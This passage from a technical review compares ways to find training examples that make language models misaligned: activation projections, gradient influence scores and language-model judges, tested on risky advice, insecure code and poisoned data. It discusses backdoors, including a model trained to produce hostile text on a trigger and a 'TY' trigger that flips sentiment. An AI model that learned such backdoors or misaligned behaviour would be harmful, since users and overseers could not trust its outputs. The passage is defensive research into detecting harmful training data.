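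Rosser and Lee tried a version for SFT data, which has no rejected responses. They ran each training example through both the starting model and the fine-tuned model, and took the difference in average activations. The score is the cosine similarity between this difference and the average difference on prompts that elicit the behaviour. This version also needs a model that has already been fine-tuned.

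Comparing accepted with rejected responses ignores what the model would have written itself. In *where do llm values come from*, this led to a wrong prediction about a preference dataset meant to teach harmlessness. The accepted responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the differences pointed towards safety, but DPO on this data made an OLMo model less safe. According to the post, the accepted responses were still much less safe than what the model would have written. For example, if a rejected response projects to 2.0 on a malice direction, the accepted one to 1.0 and the model's own to −1.0, the pair scores −1.0. That score suggests training on the pair would reduce malice, even though the accepted response is 2.0 above the model's own.

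### Concept Influence

A trait direction can also serve as the target of a gradient score, as it does in Concept Influence, which Kowal and colleagues introduced in February 2026. For a test input x_test, the activation along v is f(x_test) = vᵀa(x_test), and the influence of a training example z is

I(z) = −∇f(x_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradients are with respect to the model's weights, H is the Hessian, and L is the training loss, as before. The test input is an evaluation question with an answer that shows the trait strongly. A positive score means that giving z more weight would raise the trait activation. Kowal and colleagues include the minus sign in their formula for ordinary influence functions but omit it from the one for Concept Influence, which as printed would give the most harmful examples the lowest scores.

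The vector v doesn't have to represent a trait named in advance. Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter model to produce hostile text whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then compared sparse features (directions that are each active on only a few inputs) across different combinations of model and data, and used the features that seemed new as v, without any information about the trigger. With these features, Concept Influence ranked the trigger examples with an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.946, where a random ranking would score about 0.5. However, the model and the backdoor were both very simple, and harmful traits are likely to be less distinct.

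### From influence to projection

Kowal and colleagues argue that projection difference is a simplified form of Concept Influence. With the minus sign restored, their argument runs as follows:

1. Set the Hessian to the identity matrix. The score becomes −∇f(x_test)ᵀ∇L(z), a dot product of two gradients.
2. Apply the chain rule at the layer where v is defined. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of that layer's activations with respect to the weights, and let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. Then ∇f(x_test) = J_testᵀv and ∇L(z) = J_trainᵀg, so the score is −vᵀMg, where M = J_test J_trainᵀ.
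3. Set M, the cross-input kernel, to the identity matrix as well. This leaves −vᵀg.
4. Replace −g with the activation difference a(x, y) − a(x, y′). The result is vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)], the projection difference.

Dropping the model's own response then gives the plain projection.

The last step needs the minus sign because the gradient g points in the direction that raises the loss, so −g points towards activations that make the training response more likely. This is also roughly the direction from the model's own response to the training response. Kowal and colleagues dropped the sign earlier, so they make the projection difference proportional to +vᵀg when it should be proportional to −vᵀg. Restoring the sign at the start corrects this, and a high score then marks a harmful example throughout.

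The kernel M describes how much a weight update from the training example carries over to the test input. For a single linear layer, M is the identity matrix multiplied by the dot product of the layer's training and test inputs. If those inputs are at right angles, M is zero, and training on one has no effect on the other. Setting M to the identity removes the test input from the formula, so a screen no longer needs a harmful answer to compare with. It also assumes that updates carry over equally well from every training example. That assumption may help explain why projection scores became less reliable in Kowal and colleagues' experiments when the training data was far from the subject of the test questions, as with wrong answers to school mathematics problems.

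The steps before step 4 are algebra, but step 4 rests on an argument by Kowal and colleagues that a large loss gradient corresponds to a large difference between the activations of the two responses. This holds in the extreme case where the model is already almost certain to give the training response, since both quantities are then close to zero. In general, the two quantities are different, because the gradient depends on the training response and on all the later layers of the model, while the activation difference compares two texts that may differ in length, style and subject.

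Activation differences may be useful even if they approximate −g poorly. *Where do LLM values come from* used both to predict how training would change a model's values, and the activation differences gave more consistent results. We would expect them to do worse than −g if they were only a rough stand-in for it.

### How far the scores agree

Kowal and colleagues also measured how the scores correlated on four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong mathematics. Vector Filter, projection difference and Concept Influence nearly always correlated more strongly with one another than the two projection scores did with the ordinary influence function. Concept Influence and the influence function correlated at 0.37 to 0.45 on every dataset except medical advice. These correlations are modest given that both methods use the same training gradients and approximate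 Hessian, and they are well below the agreement Paulo and colleagues found between different seeds of one model.

Kowal and colleagues conclude that the methods measure two different notions of influence. Gradient methods estimate an example's effect on the trained model, while projections measure how closely the example's activations align with the trait direction before training. An example can therefore score high on one and low on the other. A malicious response to which the model already assigns high probability has a large plain projection but a small gradient. An unremarkable piece of flawed code might have a small projection and still push the weights in a harmful direction.

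Concept Influence is a gradient method, but its ranking resembles those of the projections because they all use the trait direction v. So whether a method targets a trait direction or a particular harmful answer seems to affect its ranking at least as much as whether it uses gradients or activations. Correlations between rankings don't show which ranking is better. Testing that requires retraining.

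### Predicting a dataset's effect from its average

Finding high-scoring examples that could have taught a trait is not enough to predict what the whole dataset will teach, because some examples rank highest in any dataset. Goodfire found many pairs in the OLMo 2 data that favoured refusing harmful requests, but the model still learned to comply more often. Several studies have therefore averaged activations over a dataset to forecast its effect before training.

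In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels took the differences in activations between accepted and rejected responses in DPO data and projected them onto directions for a large set of values. The predicted changes had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the changes measured after training. *where do llm values come from*, a longer account, covers 265 values and more models, and describes the overall results as somewhat inconclusive. A random 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions to the whole. For SFT, text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text without using the model being trained, worked better than activations. But they failed on a dataset of buggy code, where activations had moderate success. This suggests activations are most useful when the effect of the data is not apparent from its subject.

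Much of this success may come from predicting whether the model becomes more or less inclined to refuse, since many of the values rise and fall together with that inclination. The study also had to compare values with one another, because a trait direction may have a generic component that almost any dataset aligns with. A positive average projection therefore does not by itself show that the trait will grow. The method did not predict the size of the changes. For example, it did not predict that models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice would become openly misaligned.

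Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, do not use a trait direction at all. They average the activations at the last token of each training example, add a multiple of this average to the untrained model's activations at every layer, and see how the model then behaves. They tested this on data that had been filtered to look unrelated to the preference it would instil. The results for Qwen3-14B show how often the model named each item as its favourite:

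| Favourite | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecasts were close for pandas and the UK, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. They also depend on what multiple of the average is used. The researchers tried multiples between 0 and 8 and reported the best result, but a developer who doesn't know the outcome could not necessarily pick the best multiple. In a test with harmless instruction data that touched on safety, adding the average raised the model's rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 43.25%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 46%. Subtracting it should have lowered the rate if the average captured what the model learns from the data. The method also forecasts only the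 effect of a whole dataset, so developers cannot yet use it to choose which examples to remove.

Nadaf found a further problem with forecasts made before training. A first-order estimate from the untrained weights predicted which test prompts would shift most during fine-tuning, with a correlation near 0.8, but the estimate for one dataset predicted the shifts caused by another nearly as well. The estimate mostly captured how easily each prompt shifts under any training. A forecast therefore needs to be tested against the shifts caused by other datasets before its accuracy can be credited to the data it was made from.

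## Scoring examples by having a language model read them

A judge needs only the text of a training example, and nothing from the model that developers are about to train. Developers send the prompt and response to a language model with instructions, and it returns a verdict or a number. This method is easy to set up, but the score cannot reflect how a particular model will respond to the data.

### Turning a verdict into a ranking

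A verdict of safe or unsafe is often too coarse, because bad examples vary in how harmful they are. Kowal and colleagues found that training on some of them produces models with higher trait scores than training on others. Most judges therefore return a graded score, usually based on a rubric that defines each score.

Reddy and colleagues used a rubric to filter Tulu 3, an open post-training dataset of 939,343 examples. Qwen 3 8B read each prompt and response and returned a whole number from 0 (suitable for everyone, including children) to 5 (hate speech, threats or instructions for illegal acts), with a short reason. They then removed the worst-scoring 20%, breaking ties at random.

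With only six possible scores, ties can decide most of what the filter removes. The judge filter removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of three mathematics subsets, and 15.5% of a coding subset. Reddy and colleagues take these uniform rates as a sign that the judge responds only to surface content, but random tie-breaking would also explain them. If nearly all of these examples scored 0, and too few examples elsewhere scored higher to fill the 20% quota, the filter would fill the rest with randomly chosen zeros, removing zeros at the same rate in every subset. A rate of 15.5% would imply that only about 5% of Tulu 3 scored above 0, and that nearly three-quarters of the removed examples were chosen at random.

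Token probabilities can give a finer score. If a judge assigns a probability of 70% to the answer 0 and 30% to the answer 1, its expected score is 0.3, which ranks the example above one certain to get 0. Kowal et al. and Paulo et al. graded their trained models' answers this way, and the same calculation would work for a judge scoring training examples.

### WildGuard's probabilities as a score

Safety classifiers are another kind of judge. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 86,759 examples to moderate chatbot conversations. For each exchange, the model predicts whether the user's request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful.

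WildGuard labelled all of Paulo and colleagues' bad-advice examples harmful, so they ranked the examples by the log-probabilities behind that verdict. For instance, if WildGuard gives "yes" a probability of 0.999 for one response and 0.95 for another, it labels both harmful, but the first ranks as more harmful because its log-probability is higher (−0.001 versus −0.051).

However, this probability measures how confident the classifier is that a response is harmful, not how harmful it is. Rao and colleagues trained WildGuard on yes-or-no labels, which did not require it to assign higher probabilities to more serious harm. Advice that is obviously bad but trivial could therefore rank above a subtle error that might kill someone. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the log-probabilities were not calibrated for their task and that a better measure of harmfulness may exist.

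WildGuard was also trained partly on GPT-4's labels. When Rao and colleagues checked 500 items, GPT-4's labels matched those of the majority of human annotators 92% of the time for harmful requests and 95% for refusals, but only 82% for harmful responses. A screen for training data depends mainly on judging whether responses are harmful. The annotators also agreed with one another least about harmful responses, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.72 for refusals.

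### Comparing the two responses in a preference pair

To rank DPO data, Goodfire had GPT-5-mini score the toxicity of the accepted and rejected responses in each pair from 0 to 100, then subtracted the rejected response's score from the accepted response's score. A pair with scores of 80 (accepted) and 5 (rejected) gets 75, and a pair with two equally toxic responses gets 0.

The behaviour Goodfire was tracing appeared only when a harmful request came with a formatting instruction, but the toxicity prompt did not mention formatting instructions. Goodfire therefore tried a second prompt, which reserved the highest scores for harmful responses that also followed detailed instructions. Filtering the data with it brought no significant improvement. This may be because both prompts produce a large difference in score in the clearest cases, where the accepted response complies with a harmful request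 and the rejected one refuses.

When the Allen Institute for AI built the dataset these pairs come from, GPT-4o graded several responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring one became the accepted response. So where Goodfire's judge gave a pair a high toxicity difference, GPT-4o had scored the more toxic response higher. Two judges with different instructions can rank the same responses in opposite orders.

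### How the question limits what a judge can find

The prompts in these studies set their judges quite different tasks:

| Prompt | Judge | Scale | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rubric for Tulu 3 | Qwen 3 8B | 0 to 5 | The text is unsuitable for a general audience |
| Toxicity prompt for OLMo 2's preference data | GPT-5-mini | 0 to 100 | The response is harmful |
| Indirect-influence prompt for OLMo 3's SFT data | Gemini 3 Flash | −5 to +5 | The response could teach a named behaviour, whatever its subject |

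The Tulu 3 rubric comes from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which introduced it to filter web pages before pretraining. Mild swearing scores 1, casual medical or financial advice without a disclaimer scores 2, and detailed advice that could lead to harm scores 4. The judge gives the text the highest score that any part of it qualifies for. Sound medical advice can therefore score 2 because it lacks a disclaimer. Insecure code can score 0 because no level of the rubric covers programming flaws.

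The rubric can also penalise examples in which the assistant refuses a harmful request, though these could be useful safety training. A prompt that describes a crime may qualify for a 4 even if the assistant refuses to help. WildJailbreak and WildGuard's training data both contain many harmful requests, and the judge filter removed 32.8% of the Tulu 3 examples from WildJailbreak and 44.3% of those from WildGuard, about two and three times the rate for the mathematics subsets. The WildJailbreak examples that Reddy and colleagues print are all refusals.

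Rosser and Lee asked the judge more directly about the effect of training. They described a behaviour, such as telling distressed users that their feelings are valid, and asked the judge to look for patterns in the response that could make a model more likely to show it. These patterns included accepting false premises, deferring to the user's authority and avoiding disagreement. They also told the judge to "Ignore topical relevance entirely", so a response about tax law could get a high score if it was too deferential.

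With this wording, the judge can score an example without regard to its subject, but the scores depend on a theory of how the behaviour spreads. Rosser and Lee changed only the description and rubric from one behaviour to the next. When they looked for the source of a model's habit of using bold text, for example, the judge still received a list of signs of deference. They also told the judge that most standard coding answers should score 0. Yet training on coding problems alone brought out most of the behaviours they studied, so they were instructing the judge to treat much of the relevant data as neutral.

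None of these prompts is well suited to finding insecure code. Suppose a user asks for a function that looks up a customer by name, and the response inserts the name directly into a database query, leaving the database open to attack. The response is polite, suitable for children and typical of coding data. A judge told to look for security flaws would have a good chance of catching it, but developers would have to suspect insecure code before giving that instruction. A gradient score instead requires examples of the harmful behaviour, which may look nothing like the training data that causes it.

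### Why developers might prefer a judge

A judge doesn't need access to the weights of the model being trained. Developers can use the strongest model available through an API as the judge, and they can screen data before fine-tuning. To look for a different trait, they only have to rewrite the prompt. They can also reuse the scores for any number of models without paying for the judging again.

Unlike a gradient similarity score, a judge's score can also come with reasons that a person can check. Maini and colleagues found some mistakes this way. Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for young children, citing illegal activity. Anyone who reads these reasons next to the text can see that the scores are wrong.

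The order of the output affects how informative a reason is, because a language model writes one token at a time and a reason written after the score cannot have influenced it. The Tulu 3 format puts the score first. Rosser and Lee asked for the reasoning first, with quotations from the example, so the reasoning could affect the score.

### A score that ignores the model being trained

A judge's score depends only on the prompt and the response, while gradient influence and activation projection also depend on the weights of the model that computes them. A judge's score therefore can't reflect whether an example would harm one model more than another. Paulo and colleagues found that the most harmful examples differ between models, so no single ranking by content can be best for all of them. A judge also gives a villain's speech the same score whether the model being trained would already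 write a similar one or has never produced anything like it.

Developers could partly fix this by also showing the judge the model's own response and asking how the training response differs. This would be a text version of projection difference, and it would also require generating a response to every prompt. None of the judges described here works this way.

Gradient scores depend on the model used to compute them, but that model is not always the one being trained. Reddy and colleagues computed their gradients with Qwen 3 0.6B and then used the same filtered dataset to train larger Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Any advantage their gradient filter had over the judge must therefore have come from something other than information about the particular model being trained.

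A judge that reads one example at a time can also miss patterns across a dataset. One answer with a security flaw looks like an ordinary mistake, but 6,000 such answers without any warnings look deliberate. Gradients from a model already trained on all 6,000 can reflect the pattern, because the pattern has changed the model's weights. A developer could show a judge many examples at once, but its verdict would then apply to the group and not identify which examples to remove.

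A judge can detect only problems that are visible in the text. VentureBeat quotes the persona-vectors researchers as reporting that projection finds samples that "may evade LLM-based detection", including some that a judge had failed to flag. A more knowledgeable judge should help with errors an expert could spot, such as a subtly wrong drug dose, but it should help much less when an example contains no error or harmful content.

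### What agreement with another model's labels can establish

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing it with a stronger model. Rosser and Lee chose their judge and refined its prompt on 100 training documents, using Claude Opus 4.6's scores as the correct answers. Maini and colleagues tested their classifiers against labels from GPT-4o-mini. Such tests can catch a judge that misapplies the rubric, such as Maini and colleagues' Llama models, which often gave a 4 or 5 to text that GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers had scored 0.

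But agreement about the text does not show that either model can predict the effect of training on it. Claude Opus 4.6 had no data on the effect of removing any of the 100 documents. If both models wrongly treat deferential answers as teaching a behaviour, they can agree perfectly and still rank the data badly.

A judge can agree closely with moderately useful labels and still predict the true effects of examples poorly. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with a stronger model's labels, and those labels have a correlation of 0.3 with the true effects. The correlation between the judge's scores and the true effects could then be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.69. Narrowing this range requires comparing the scores with the true effects directly.

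Poor agreement can be just as hard to interpret. Maini and colleagues found that the labels from Llama Guard 3, another safety classifier, agreed poorly with those from GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini had used their rubric, whereas Llama Guard 3 has its own definition of unsafe content. The disagreement may reflect these different definitions, and it does not show which classifier would better identify data that misaligns a model.

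Paulo and colleagues checked this more directly by having a judge rate bad advice for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, confidence and the vulnerability of the user, then comparing the ratings with gradient influence. Wrongness and overconfidence were most clearly related to influence, but only moderately. Since influence scores are estimates, they also trained models on data selected by each rating. These selections changed the misalignment rate less than selections by gradient influence did.

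## Experiments that mix known good and known bad examples

When researchers build a training set by mixing good and bad examples, they know which ones are bad. They can count how many of these a screen catches, then retrain the model to see whether removing them helped. The results depend heavily on how similar the good and bad examples are and how common the bad ones are.

### Risky financial advice among ordinary chats

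Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, but training on the chats alone did not. For each screen, the researchers ranked all 12,000 examples, removed the top 6,000 and retrained the model on the rest. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, used a new rubric but the same instructions about indirect influence as in their main study. The activation method scored each example by how fine-tuning had changed the model's activations on it. GPT-4o then graded 100 answers to each of eight questions.

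| Screen | Risky advice removed | Ordinary chats removed | Recall | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 18.72% |
| Random removal | 3,019 | 2,981 | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 1,942 | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Linear probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 163 | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0 | 100% | 0.00% |

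The judge did best on both measures. It missed 163 pieces of risky advice, too few to cause any measured misalignment. Precision equals recall in every row because the number of examples removed was the same as the number of bad examples. A developer who didn't know how much of the data was bad could not choose the number to remove this way.

EK-FAC found more of the risky advice than the activation method did, yet the model retrained on its selection gave about twice as many misaligned answers. EK-FAC may have missed the more harmful examples, although a gradient score is meant to find those. The difference may also come from variation between training runs, since each figure appears to come from a single retrained model. With about 800 answers per model, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a gap of six percentage points. It could easily explain the 1.8-point gap between EK-FAC and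 random removal, so this test gives little evidence that EK-FAC helped.

The main weakness of the test is that nearly all the bad examples are about money and few of the good ones are, so a search for words like "invest" and "loan" might have done almost as well as the judge. Rosser and Lee told the judge to ignore the topic, but the mixture had no matching set of sound financial advice to test whether it did. The results show that removing the right examples can eliminate the misalignment, but not how well any of the screens can tell bad advice from good on the same subject.

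### Good and bad answers on the same subjects

Kowal and colleagues avoided this problem with four datasets whose good and bad halves cover the same subject: political opinions, medical advice, code and school mathematics. In one medical example, a diabetic asks about sometimes skipping insulin. The good answer warns that this is never safe, while the bad one suggests skipping every third dose. In a mathematics problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The bad answer doubles 48 instead of halving it and gets a total of 144.

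The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each of four datasets and compared four ways of ranking the training examples: the ordinary influence function, Concept Influence (a gradient score that targets a trait direction), projection difference, and plain projection (Vector Filter). For each ranking, they removed different shares of the data from the top or the bottom, retrained the model, and had a grader score how evil its answers were on a scale from 0 to 100. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets.

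The projections did better than the ordinary influence function on opinions and medical advice, where the training data resembled the questions used to measure evil. They did much worse on the flawed mathematics, where plain projection sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples and projection difference was less reliable than the gradient methods. The reason may be that incorrect mathematics contains little malice for a projection to detect.

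The methods ranked less consistently in other settings. Kowal and colleagues report in their main text that Concept Influence outperformed the ordinary influence function for every domain and trait, and their other experiments largely support this. But when they measured sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary influence function did worse than the methods that use a trait direction, and even plain projection worked well. Insecure code did not misalign Llama, so there was no misalignment for a screen to prevent. None of these comparisons included a language-model judge.

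Kowal and colleagues also trained models on only the highest-ranked examples. Training on the top 10–20% of a dataset could produce a more evil model than training on all of it. The full code dataset gave an evil score of about 1, while its examples ranked highest for influence gave a score roughly ten times as high.

This shows that a small part of a dataset can be enough to misalign a model, and that a dataset can contain some potent examples even if training on all of it has only a mild effect. It doesn't show that the selected examples are much worse than other bad ones. Half of each full dataset was good data, which may have counteracted the bad half, and a successful ranking leaves out most of the good data. It would be fairer to compare the selected examples with an equally large random sample of the bad ones.

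Kowal and colleagues relied mainly on retraining to evaluate the methods, although their labels would have let them report precision, recall and AUC for every one. They do plot precision for a variant that removes whole groups of examples that share a sparse feature, such as criminality or conspiracy theories. Concept Influence had higher precision than the ordinary influence function, but mostly after more than half the data had been removed. In a half-bad dataset, even a perfect screen would have run out of bad examples by that point, and its precision could not exceed 62.5% once 80% of the data was removed. Concept Influence's advantage is therefore greatest where a screen is already discarding a lot of good data.

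### Matched secure and insecure code

Reddy and colleagues set a harder test by using gradients to separate insecure code from secure code, because the training examples have little in common with the harm they cause. To collect harmful answers for comparison, they asked misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral Small 24B questions unrelated to code and kept only the answers that Claude 5 Opus judged clearly misaligned.

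They repeated the test with the original models, which had not trained on insecure code:

| Model computing the gradients | Source of the harmful answers | AUC after insecure-code training | AUC before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.865 | 0.431 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.832 | 0.502 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.604 | 0.552 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.247 | 0.535 |

If the scores for secure and insecure code follow bell curves of equal width, the best results imply that removing the top-scoring half would give a precision of about 78% with Mistral and 57% with Qwen, compared with 50% for random removal. Mistral's gradients would make a useful screen, but Qwen's would be only slightly better than chance.

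The AUCs before training are close to 0.5, and Mistral's is below it. Smaller Qwen models that had not trained on insecure code did little better, with AUCs from 0.507 (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.590 (14 billion). The method would therefore be a poor way to check a dataset in advance, because a developer would have to fine-tune a model on the suspect data before it could find much. It might still explain where misalignment came from.

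The AUC of 0.247 is far below chance, so a screen using these scores would mostly remove secure code. Qwen's gradients evidently differ between secure and insecure code, but whether the insecure examples look more harmful depends on whose answers are used as the target.

Part of the separation may simply reflect which examples the models had already seen. The misaligned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, and familiar examples may produce different gradients from new ones. Testing the method on new insecure code would help rule this out. Reddy and colleagues did not retrain either model without the high-scoring code, so the AUCs do not establish that removing it would reduce misalignment.

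### Removing only part of the bad data

Paulo and colleagues' experiment with an even mixture of good and bad advice included both a judge and retraining. The judge, WildGuard, reached an AUC of 0.9998, against 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Because both halves of the mixture were advice, WildGuard could not have reached that score just by telling advice from ordinary chat. This strengthens the case that a judge can recognise openly bad answers, which the risky-finance test could not establish.

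The paper's text is inconsistent about which method did better after retraining, calling WildGuard equally effective in one sentence and EK-FAC better in the next. In the plotted results, EK-FAC did slightly better, both when the researchers removed the examples ranked most harmful and when they removed those ranked safest.

All of the examples that WildGuard selected for removal were bad, compared with 96% of EK-FAC's. Half the dataset was bad advice and only a fifth of the dataset was removed, so bad advice still made up 37.5% of the remaining data after WildGuard's selection and 38.5% after EK-FAC's. Since these shares were nearly equal, the result depended on which bad examples remained.

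The size of the quota may therefore help explain why a judge won so clearly in Rosser and Lee's test but not here. They removed as many examples as there were bad ones, so a judge that could tell bad from good could remove almost everything harmful. If Paulo and colleagues had removed half of their mixture, WildGuard would have left almost no bad advice. EK-FAC would have left about a sixth of it, if its scores also follow bell curves of equal width. Separating bad from good matters most when the quota is large enough to remove all the bad data, but with a smaller quota it also matters which bad examples are removed first.

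Paulo and colleagues also trained models on only a fifth of the mixture. A random fifth misaligned the model, and the fifth that either method ranked most harmful misaligned it more. The fifth that either method ranked safest caused no misalignment, even though about 4% of EK-FAC's selection was bad advice. So a ranking with some mistakes can still yield a safe subset, at least if the developer discards most of the data.

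### A few harmful examples in a large dataset

Other mixtures contain far fewer bad examples. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 ordinary instructions, so 5% of the data was bad. After fine-tuning on this mixture, three chat models answered at least 99% of harmful test requests, compared with between 0.5% and 11% after training on clean data.

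RepT (representation gradient tracing) builds a signature for each example from the activation at the last token of the prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response. It scores each training example by the cosine similarity between its signature and that of a harmful exchange with the fine-tuned model.

Between 96.6% and 99.2% of RepT's top 250 examples were harmful, depending on the model. The figure was 24–29% for LESS and 10–23% for the influence function. Random selection would give 5%. LESS did much better on its top ten examples, of which 90–98% were harmful. LESS would therefore be useful for finding a few suspicious examples to read, but not for cleaning the dataset.

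RepT's near-perfect result is less impressive than it looks because the prompt alone could reveal which examples were harmful. The harmful examples came from collections of dangerous requests, the good ones came from a general instruction dataset, and RepT directly uses the model's representation of the prompt. In a separate test, Li and colleagues again put the distinguishing feature in the prompt, adding the trigger "TY" to the start of 250 prompts and changing the sentiment of the responses. More than 99% of RepT's top 250 examples were poisoned, while the gradient methods stayed close to chance. The comparison included no language-model judge, and Li and colleagues measured how well RepT found the examples, not how the models behaved after retraining without them.

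The ranking of the other methods also changed with the task. LESS was better than the influence function at finding harmful examples but worse at finding false facts, such as answers that gave the symbol for silver as "Na". A method's success at tracing facts is therefore weak evidence that it will find harmful data.

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, used an even smaller share of unsafe examples and did retrain their models. They added 97 unsafe examples from ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, to 41,573 ordinary chats. A second dataset used 65 unsafe examples from XSTest-Response instead. The paper gives the share of unsafe data as below 0.025%, but these counts work out at about 0.23% and 0.16%. Both datasets also contained more than 100 safe responses to unsafe requests, so a screen could not succeed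 just by flagging unsafe requests.

DABUF, the method from Pan and colleagues, first uses Llama Guard 3 as a judge to flag fewer than 200 examples, which people then check by hand. The confirmed unsafe examples become the target for a gradient score similar to LESS. Pan and colleagues found that using the model's own harmful answers as the target worked poorly, because long answers contain many harmless words that dilute the signal. If the confirmed examples also count towards DABUF's recall, some of that recall comes from examples that Llama Guard and the annotators had already found.

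The researchers removed each screen's top 100 examples and retrained two models. They then tested them on 30 unsafe prompts for ToxicChat and 20 for XSTest:

| Dataset | Screen | Bad examples in the top 100 | Unsafe answers, Llama-3-8B | Unsafe answers, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | None | – | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| ToxicChat | Llama Guard 3 | 33 | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuard | 46 | 27 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
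| ToxicChat | DABUF | 51 (Llama), 52 (Gemma) | 26 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| XSTest | None | – | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| XSTest | Llama Guard 3 | 57 | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| XSTest | WildGuard | 59 | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| XSTest | DABUF | 57 (Llama), 53 (Gemma) | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

DABUF found the most bad examples in ToxicChat, and WildGuard found the most in XSTest. Pan and colleagues attribute WildGuard's result to the similarity between XSTest and its training data. The models retrained after filtering with DABUF gave the fewest unsafe answers in all four cases, which fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that a gradient score can remove fewer bad examples and still help more. But the evidence is weak, because DABUF beat WildGuard by only one or two answers in three cases and by four in the other.

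These results are harder to interpret because the mixture also included examples of how to handle unsafe requests safely. Gemma gave 14 unsafe answers to the 20 XSTest prompts after training on the ordinary chats alone, but only three after training on the mixture that DABUF had filtered, probably because of those examples. A screen that removed these safe examples along with the unsafe ones could lose part of this benefit.

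*DATE-LM*, a benchmark by Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), places fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary chats, with and without safe refusals of similar requests. The gradient methods became substantially worse at finding the unsafe examples when refusals were present. Refusals and unsafe answers both respond to dangerous requests, so they can easily receive similar scores. Tests without refusals, including RepT's, are therefore likely to overstate how well a screen would work on post-training data, where refusals are common. No method was best across all of the benchmark's tasks, which also included selecting useful data and tracing facts. In some applications, simpler methods such as a safety classifier matched or beat the gradient methods.

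Pan and colleagues also tested gender bias, which most safety classifiers have no category for. They added 150 gender-biased examples to 10,000 biographies labelled with the person's occupation, then measured how much more often the model recognised male physicians as physicians than female ones. DABUF's top 100 included 61 biased examples with Llama and 67 with Gemma, compared with 50 for a ranking by text embeddings. Removing DABUF's selection reduced the gap from 0.16 to 0.14 in Llama and from 0.08 to 0.02 in Gemma. Removing the embedding selection increased Llama's gap to 0.28, even though half of the removed examples were biased.

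### Precision when bad examples are rare

Rosser and Lee's counts make it possible to estimate what the same screens would do with rarer bad data. The judge caught 97.3% of the risky advice and wrongly flagged 163 of the 6,000 ordinary chats, a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. The probe caught 76.4% and had a false-alarm rate of 23.6%. If a share p of the data is bad, a screen with recall r and false-alarm rate f has a precision of

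rp / [rp + f(1 − p)].

With r and f held fixed, this gives:

| Share of the data that is bad | Judge's precision | Probe's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97.3% | 76.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 80% | 26% |
| 1 in 100 | 27% | 3.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.5% | 0.3% |

In a dataset of 100,000 examples with 100 bad ones, the judge would flag about 97 of the bad examples along with 2,700 good ones, and the probe would flag about 76 along with 23,600 good ones. A developer might accept losing 2.7% of a large dataset to remove nearly all the bad examples, but probably wouldn't accept losing almost a quarter of it. Even a 2.7% loss could be harmful if most of the wrongly flagged examples were refusals or other useful safety data.

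These estimates are pessimistic in one respect, because they use a threshold that flagged half the data. A developer looking for rare bad examples would flag far fewer, which lowers recall but can greatly improve precision. In the ToxicChat mixture, only about one example in 430 was bad, but WildGuard's top 100 contained 46 bad examples, a precision of 46%. The other 54 were false alarms, about 0.13% of the more than 41,000 good examples. The top 100 missed more than half of the bad examples.

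If one in 1,000 examples is bad, a screen that catches 90% of the bad ones with 50% precision must have a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. In a test with 6,000 good examples, that is five or six false alarms, too few to measure the rate accurately. A test of a screen for rare data therefore needs many more good examples than bad ones, including the kinds of good examples the screen is most likely to mistake for bad ones.

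## Experiments on data that all looks harmful

When every training example is bad, a screen gains nothing by telling bad from good. A screen that flags a fifth of the data has 100% precision and 20% recall whichever examples it picks, and its AUC is undefined because there are no good examples. Its scores are then useful only if they predict how much each example adds to the trained model's misalignment, which researchers have to check by retraining. Data that is half good and half bad is a weaker test, since a screen can do well by finding the bad half even if it ranks the examples within that half at random.

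### Removing a fifth of the bad advice

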